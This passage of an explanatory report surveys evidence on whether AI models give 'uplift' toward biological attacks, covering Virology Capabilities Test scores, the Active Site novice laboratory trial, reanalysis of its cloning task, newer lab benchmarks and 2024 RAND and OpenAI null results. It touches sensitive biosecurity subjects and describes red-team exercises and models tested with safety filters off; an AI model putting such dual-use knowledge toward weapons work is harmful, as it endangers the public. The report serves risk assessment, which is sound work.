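# Assessing Future AI-Enabled Biological Threats and Communicating the Uncertainty

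## What is an AI-enabled biological threat?

An AI-enabled biological threat is the possibility that someone will use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to help cause harm with a pathogen or a toxin. According to *The New Danger*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, a biological weapon usually consists of an agent, such as a bacterium or a virus, and a means of spreading it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which 189 states have joined, bans such weapons however they are made. Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, points out that the ban depends on purpose, so it makes no legal difference whether a weapon-maker used AI.

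CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that even some non-experts could cause biological harm before these models existed. AI matters to the extent that it adds to this risk. No AI-enabled attack had happened as of February 2026, when the news site Transformer reviewed the evidence in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so every estimate of how much AI adds rests on indirect evidence.

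Researchers call the addition "uplift", meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, insist on this comparison because much information about biological weapons is already published. A model that only repeats this information, even accurately, probably doesn't change anyone's abilities. But they do count speed, so a model that finds and combines public facts far faster than a person with a search engine gives uplift even if it adds no new facts.

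Uplift is hard to police because biology is "dual use", meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Even an honest scientist may be wrong about what the work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

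### Novices with known methods, experts with new ones

The discussion involves two kinds of AI model. A large language model (LLM) is a general model trained mainly on text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological structures. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) raises a different concern about each, and most later writing follows it.

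The concern with LLMs is wider access. With a model's help, a novice, someone with little or no laboratory experience, might be able to do what previously required training. Unlike a search engine, an LLM can combine many sources, explain them in terms a beginner can follow, and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. This can be dangerous even without new methods, because more people could use the existing ones.

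The concern with design tools is that an expert, meaning someone with professional training in the relevant biology, might use them to make an agent worse than any found in nature. Sandbrink called terrorism with such an agent a low-probability scenario, because very few people have the motive and the design work would still take skill, time and money. He also suggested that more predictable agents could make biological weapons more attractive to states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might harm friendly troops. The technology has advanced somewhat since he wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model that generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. It adds that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so someone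 still has to test them in a laboratory.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a Chinese risk analysis, makes the same distinction between lowering barriers to known agents and enhancing existing ones. In a discussion of *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026), the research organisation RAND adds a third route, which is help in getting around controls on materials.

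The two kinds of model are increasingly used together. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and understood little of the result. An AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) can now run such tools and explain the output in plain language. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat advances in the two as complementary. If they are right, some of the experts' new abilities will eventually reach people with less training. It is unclear how soon this will happen. The *International AI Safety Report* found little research on how much chat interfaces help beginners use these tools, and a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who are already skilled.

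### The stages of an attack, and what the tests cover

Any attacker has to go through the same general steps: decide to attack, make a plan, get materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar list for safety testing but leaves out the decision to attack. Its stages are ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification (anything that makes the social effects worse).

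Developers test models in three main ways. Benchmarks score models on fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-team exercises, people play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a model. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources. Most tests concern guidance on designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory, according to Transformer, although these methods can in principle cover every stage from ideation onwards. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds such tests, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

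Ackerman and colleagues regard this as a serious gap. General-purpose models may be good at choosing a target and avoiding detection, which are not biological problems. A long list of separate questions can also hide how the stages depend on one another. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three quarters of the questions about practical skill, but whose low score would understate the danger because its answers to the rest happen to form fairly complete instructions for one task.

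The physical stages are even harder to study. Studying them directly could break national security law or the weapons conventions, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some of the evidence, especially about states, is classified. No public test covers an attack from first idea to release, and none will, for good reason.

### What an assessor would have to know

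Tests provide fairly good evidence of what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. An assessor needs four more quantities to estimate the danger, and each is less certain than the test score.

How much an AI model adds to a biological threat depends on the user. A state programme starts with trained staff and would ask about techniques at the edge of the science, while a small extremist cell would ask basic questions about a much simpler agent. The same answer could be worthless to the state but valuable to the cell. Ackerman and colleagues urge testers to pay more attention to low-skill groups, which they consider more likely to attempt an attack and to benefit from help.

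The threat also depends on how many people would try to carry out an attack. AI may increase this number, because access to a capable model can make would-be attackers more confident. Sandbrink observes that if a laboratory task merely looks more achievable, more groups will attempt it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds. This holds even if the model doesn't improve the odds of any single attempt.

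The assessor must also know which barriers remain. A design on a computer can do harm only once someone makes it, which takes equipment, materials and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink divides this skill into kinds that AI should affect differently. Chatbots largely cannot teach muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. Models can more easily pass on the small adjustments that experienced workers could describe but seldom do, and knowledge scattered across several specialisms. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review, cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Beginners also face the problem of wrong advice, which models frequently gave novices in one 2025 laboratory trial, according to an analysis by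 SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises.

The last factor is the size of the harm, which varies enormously. Pannu and colleagues prioritize pathogens that spread from person to person, because the harm from toxins and agents that do not spread is self-limiting. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. RAND is concerned with events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Those two outcomes differ by a factor of more than ten million, so "a biological attack" is too vague to assess. Analysts who express the risk as a single number multiply estimates of this sort together, and an error in any one of them carries through to the result.

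### The historical record

There are few past cases against which to calibrate these estimates. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known efforts by non-state groups to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: the 2001 anthrax letters and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme in the early 1990s.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. The cult made repeated attempts with two biological agents but, as far as anyone can tell, harmed no one with either. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with insiders. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the first edition, he stressed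 practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult did turn to chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*; Transformer gives fourteen deaths.

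Biological attacks may be rare because few people have both the motive and the skill to carry one out. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. If so, the people capable of an attack almost never want to commit one, and AI that teaches the necessary skills would supply something that was never scarce.

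Others read the same record as a warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that many malicious people of average ability lack only the skill to carry out an attack, and that AI will give it to them. The doctorate figures suggest that training in biology seldom turns people into attackers, but they do not show what people who already want to kill would do with that training.

Aum is the better test of that, and it gives some support to both sides. The cult had ample motive and money but still failed, which suggests that skill was a barrier. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped its chief scientist overcome some of his difficulties. But Bleek thinks the cult faced several obstacles besides the one that probably stopped it, and that any of them might have stopped it too, so help with one step would not have been enough. He also blames much of the failure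 on bungling, and a later group may bungle less, with or without a chatbot. Two cases cannot show how much the rate of attacks would rise if the skill barrier fell by half.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Part of assessors' uncertainty is about what current models can do and how much they help real people. More and better studies would reduce this uncertainty, but the law, the expense and the secrecy of some results slow the work. The *International AI Safety Report* cannot yet determine whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

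Uncertainty about future models is different, because a finding that is sound for today's models may not hold for later ones. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time. Anthropic says that its 2025 models tested clearly below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. Both earlier judgements may have been correct when they were made.

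Better tests will reduce uncertainty about human behaviour the least. Anthropic acknowledges that an evaluation can give evidence of a capability but cannot show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. Test designers are not attackers themselves and have to reason from past cases. Would-be attackers may also be watching the experts. After his followers failed repeatedly, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

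## Do high test scores mean AI can help a novice in the laboratory?

High test scores alone do not show that AI can help a novice in the laboratory. The best models now outscore every virologist who has taken the main test of practical virology, and novices who use models do much better on on-screen problems than novices with a search engine. But in the largest trial of novices doing laboratory work, people with 2025 models completed the core tasks about as rarely as people without them. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters for today's models because newer models can correct bad advice, but a lack of manual skill may hold a novice back whichever model they use.

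### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, which built the test, says they cover fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge. The questions emphasize troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed. The test includes methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of skills close to those needed for dangerous work but doesn't directly measure the ability to do it.

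The questions are hard to answer by guessing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with four to ten statements, and the answerer has to pick out all the true ones. Four statements give 16 possible answers and ten give 1,024, so blind guessing would succeed about 6% of the time at best. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not consult an LLM or a colleague. They scored 21.6%, which may understate their knowledge, because someone who judges most of the statements correctly can still get the question wrong.

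Models overtook expert virologists on the VCT in about two years. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. On the VCT questions that need no image, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and beat every expert who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. The newest score, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is about 61% for a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, nearly three times the expert score.

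OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for this test, and SecureBio excluded refused questions from the score. The 61% therefore measures what the model can do, which may be more than an ordinary user can get from it. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a new version that SecureBio made more resistant to shortcuts, so clues in the answer options probably don't explain the result. Progress elsewhere was uneven, and the model did worse than its predecessor on SecureBio's tests of general molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

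AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues, roughly, that a model with such scores can help in a real laboratory. Models had already passed experts on an older test of the theory relevant to weapons of mass destruction, where OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% against 60% for experts, but a model that knows theory might still be of little use in practical laboratory work. The essay argues that the VCT appears to settle this doubt because its questions concern laboratory problems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturated quickly, meaning that models came so close to full marks that the scores no longer separated them. The VCT was an exception at the time because its scores still separated models.

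SecureBio's own *2025 in Review* is more cautious, calling it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk. One difficulty is that an expert writes each question, and has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and put them into technical language. A novice whose cultured cells are dying has to do all of that before the model's knowledge is useful, and then has to recognise a bad answer.

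### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, compared novices who could use several leading LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that included the VCT. The novices did all the work on a computer ("in silico"). Some problems were multiple-choice questions, and others were long design or programming tasks with time limits of up to 13 hours.

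Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without the models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the long tasks. Each usually did one task, either with the models or without them.

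Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with LLMs also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work.

The pooled figure calls for some caution. The paper reports its most extreme gain, roughly fourfold, on a test about human pathogens, so the gain on a typical test was presumably smaller. The evidence on written questions comes from only ten people, and everyone knew whether they had access to the models. A few participants also found some of the questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one test early. These weaknesses don't seem large enough to explain the whole effect.

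Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the novices were not getting the best available help. If so, a benchmark score overstates what a novice will get from the same model today, but the gap could narrow as people get better at using models.

### The Active Site trial

None of these tests involved laboratory work. Laboratory studies of uplift had been rare and mostly very small. A 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was one of a handful of early studies that had ten or fewer participants, ran briefly, or both. A pilot of that size can show whether the method is practical, but one unusually able participant could change its result.

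*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. It was a randomised controlled trial, so chance decided who had the models. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, but they weren't typical members of the public, since most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields.

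The internet group had 76 people, who could use search engines, videos and textbooks. The other 77 had all of these plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This group started with the models available in June 2025 and received new ones as the companies released them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the outcome. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before they were assigned to groups.

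Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

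Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, which was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet.

Researchers usually compare two such rates with the risk ratio, which is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

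- With LLMs: 4 ÷ 77 = 0.052, or 5.2%
- Internet only: 5 ÷ 76 = 0.066, or 6.6%
- Risk ratio: (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

People with LLMs succeeded about a fifth less often, but this doesn't show that the models hindered them. One more success in the LLM group would have raised the ratio of the two groups' success rates to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result fits a large hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had little statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect).

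More people finished the separate tasks than finished all three core ones. Active Site gives these success rates in its summary of the trial:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Cell culture shows the clearest difference, with a risk ratio of 1.25. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with LLMs and 40 of 64 without, a gap that does meet the standard. In the full comparison, people with LLMs also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is decent but not conclusive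 evidence that LLMs help modestly with one task, because a comparison across several tasks will sometimes show an apparent benefit in one by chance, and an analysis of regular attenders leaves out anyone who gave up.

Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a single statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that people with LLMs succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them on a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that LLMs help at all.

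Across the three core tasks, the combined model estimates a ratio of 1.32, while the raw count gave 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it uses successes on easier tasks, which were more common, to inform its estimate for the hard ones. That is reasonable if LLMs help with all the tasks in a similar way, but the slightly worse result in molecular cloning is some reason to doubt that they do.

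Hong and colleagues also recorded how far participants got before they stopped, dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. The LLM group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary has the LLM group ahead at 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it counts them differently.) These steps are not independent evidence, because if more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to be ahead at the later steps too. A model of how far each participant progressed gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that LLMs helped.

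The LLM group probably made more progress, even though it didn't finish more often. Hong and colleagues point out that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. If so, the extra progress would matter for an attacker who had a year instead of eight weeks, but the trial was too short to show whether it leads to more successes.

### What the trial left out

The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test whether an LLM could help someone obtain them. The tasks were separate, so participants did not have to carry one product through from beginning to end. The cloning task was also simpler than much real cloning work. For these reasons Hong and colleagues warn that success in the trial would not show that someone could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

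In other ways the participants had a harder time than a determined person would. They could not message anyone for help, study the tasks at home or continue after the eight weeks. A real group might have money and several members, perhaps including someone with training.

The results for individual tasks are also hard to interpret because participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, and they could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. A difference between the groups on a later task may therefore partly reflect who reached it and how much time they had left.

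Hong and colleagues also say that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. People will become more skilled at using LLMs, and developers can connect models to specialised biology software or laboratory automation. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Many experts had expected a larger effect, which is one reason the result caused so much argument.

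### Is practical skill the barrier?

Novices' lack of tacit knowledge may explain the gap between scores and laboratory results, and the trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text can. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think that the models helped them less, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

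Another possible explanation is that the novices used the models poorly. Two in five people in the LLM group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem. But those who used the models more heavily, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This is evidence against the idea that novices only needed to ask more questions, though better questions might have helped.

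Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and in weeks without it, that learning to carry out a procedure in the right order or recognise a common failure takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection.

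People who argue that basic skills are common cite the 131,500 degrees awarded in the biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone, because most students have teachers and teammates to correct them.

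The Active Site trial comes closer to that situation, and its results are mixed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture with no teacher and no LLM. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, so the result supports the view of Jia and colleagues. But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning or at virus production. If they failed because their hands were untrained, tacit knowledge remains a good explanation, but if they were following a bad plan, better models could change the result.

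### What went wrong in the cloning task

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants did and when, and analysed their conversations with the LLMs. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, began with molecular cloning, the only task in which the LLM group had the lower success rate.

Part of this task needed no manual skill. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them, which anyone who understood the sequences could do on a computer. An LLM ought to be most useful at this kind of step, and the researchers could also check this step afterwards.

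In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with LLMs requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had the right plan and then failed in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them, so their requests didn't show which pieces they went on to use.

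Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces each participant used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong ones. Four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. This left 29 people who could possibly have succeeded:

- Original analysis: 12 successes ÷ 56 people = 21%
- Recount from the notebooks: 12 successes ÷ 29 people = 41%

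Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not complete the task, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable one. This weakens the tacit knowledge explanation but does not rule it out, because more than half of all the people with a workable plan still failed.

The 41% is also likely too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the lab work anyway. Those who chose correctly may well have been more careful and would have done better at everything.

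Still, bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with LLMs first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones. A novice is unlikely to catch such errors, because that takes the same knowledge they were seeking from the model.

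According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial. The 2025 models were also much worse than the 2026 models at handling poorly written questions, a serious weakness when advising beginners. The team concludes that a new trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

By a rough calculation, better advice could have raised the LLM group's success rate on the cloning task to 32%, a little less than double the internet group's 18%. This is the result if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, or about 25 of the 77 people in the group. The estimate is generous because not everyone may have been as capable at the bench as the 29, and it covers only one of the three tasks. The effect on the whole sequence could be larger if better advice helped at every stage, or much smaller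 if virus production remained just as difficult.

SecureBio has a stake in this argument because it also built the VCT, took part in the study with Scale AI and published the essay by Jia and colleagues. However, the recount depends on what participants wrote in their notebooks, not on any of SecureBio's tests.

### Newer tests of laboratory judgement

Since the trial, results on practical reasoning have been less uniform than the VCT scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that models had surpassed people with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. But on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in 2026, below an expert baseline of 54%. These results suggest that tests of seemingly similar skills can rank models and experts in opposite orders, so anyone claiming that AI has surpassed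 experts should specify the test.

Several of the newest tests use messy records from real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI said it built the benchmark because earlier ones use images and charts chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reported in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.7% when allowed extensive reasoning, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%.

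That is a large improvement, but the remaining mistakes could ruin an experiment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it selected the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. An expert would probably notice that the count was off, but a novice might base the next week's work on it. OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

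Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for models than interpreting what has already happened. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, withheld what the laboratory did next and asked the agents to commit to a next step. They then graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. (This LabBench is a different test from the older LAB-Bench, one of the eight that Zhang and colleagues used.)

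The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely matched the original decision about which experiment to do next. That isn't always an error, since another experiment might have been just as sensible. Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. This fits the trial's evidence about novices. An experienced scientist can supply the hint without thinking about it, while a beginner doesn't know that one is needed. The same model could therefore be much more useful to an expert than to a novice.

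DeepTech also describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven LLMs directed automated equipment in two laboratories through 4,079 real experiments, with no human doing the bench work. The tasks came from chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour, so they provide little direct evidence about biology. But they show how far performance can fall between a simulation and a physical laboratory. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for improving recipes in simulation and 16.46 for doing so with real equipment. In the hardest set of recipe tasks, none of the 54 runs met the strict target.

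The organisers also introduced a hidden error into how the equipment dispensed liquid. The model got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, saw a different result and correctly concluded that something in the system had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also noticed the inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered. A model that can explain an equipment fault in a written question may still handle one badly when nobody has pointed it out.

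*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a laboratory test from OpenAI's safety report on the model. The company Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 to plan and carry out a genetic engineering project on three harmless organisms, including handling the samples and recovering from mistakes. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory, but the whole exercise was simulated, so its results should not be read as if they came from a real one. The simulation also assumed an advanced facility with plenty of resources. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would indicate a worrying degree of uplift.

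## Can anyone prove that a model does not help with misuse?

No experiment can prove that a model gives no help at all. An experiment can at most show that the help is probably smaller than some stated amount for the kind of person and task tested. Several well-known studies found no statistically significant difference between people with a model and people without one. Press releases and news reports have sometimes presented these null results as findings that the model doesn't help.

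A study may find no uplift because the model makes no difference, or because the study was too small or too poorly designed to detect the difference it makes. In both cases, it is accurate to say that the study found no evidence of uplift. Claiming that the result is evidence that the model provides no uplift requires some reason to think the study would have detected uplift if there had been any.

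### Two null results from 2024

Two studies from January 2024 show how easily readers confuse these claims. Both tested models that are now long out of date.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers. Twelve main teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours a person, to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. RAND randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and one of two LLMs from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

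Plans by teams with an LLM scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the LLM had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the result is also consistent with the LLM making the plans somewhat better, and nobody knows what an improvement of 0.8 points would mean for a real attack.

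Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that unsuitable participants or a restrictive design could have produced a null result even if LLMs were dangerous. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to an LLM. An extra team of experienced LLM users got the highest score, apparently by reading the scientific literature carefully, though its score came from a less rigorous process.

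The RAND report concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what LLMs could assist with at the time. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a stronger claim from RAND's publications, that LLMs "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by a non-state actor. Walsh thinks this may be an overstatement because the study tested only the writing of plans. The report says that the research did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

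OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger experiment, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, participants with GPT-4 outscored those without it by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. These two gains are hard to compare because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

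Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance as the number of comparisons grows. OpenAI used the correction because it had compared the groups on many measures. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction. Correcting this way is a normal precaution against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that in tests of model risk, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

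OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh considered this similar to RAND's conclusion, whereas DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) presented it as a reason for caution after RAND's reassurance. The results don't really conflict. RAND's small study leaned slightly against uplift and OpenAI's leaned towards it, but OpenAI said that even with 100 participants, its study could detect only very large effects.

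### How much the Active Site trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues designed the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between the internet group and the LLM group, with about 75 people in each. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the LLM group did.

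Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures. In the internet group, 5 people succeeded and 71 did not, so the two ratios correspond to these success rates:

- Odds ratio of 2: 10 successes for every 71 failures, or 12.3%
- Odds ratio of 3: 15 successes for every 71 failures, or 17.4%

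If LLMs had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed it nearly two times in three. It would have missed a rise to about 17% roughly one time in four.

The trial is still fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, because the confidence intervals for the three core tasks and from the combined model both have an upper limit of 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably says that the data suggest "with some confidence" that LLMs had no large effect.

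An effect of 2.6 times would be larger than experts and experienced forecasters expected. Before the trial, they predicted success rates of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial can't exclude it. But the trial makes the absolute gain they expected, an extra 15 successes per 100 people, very unlikely, because so few novices succeeded with or without an LLM.

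### Designing a study to rule out an effect

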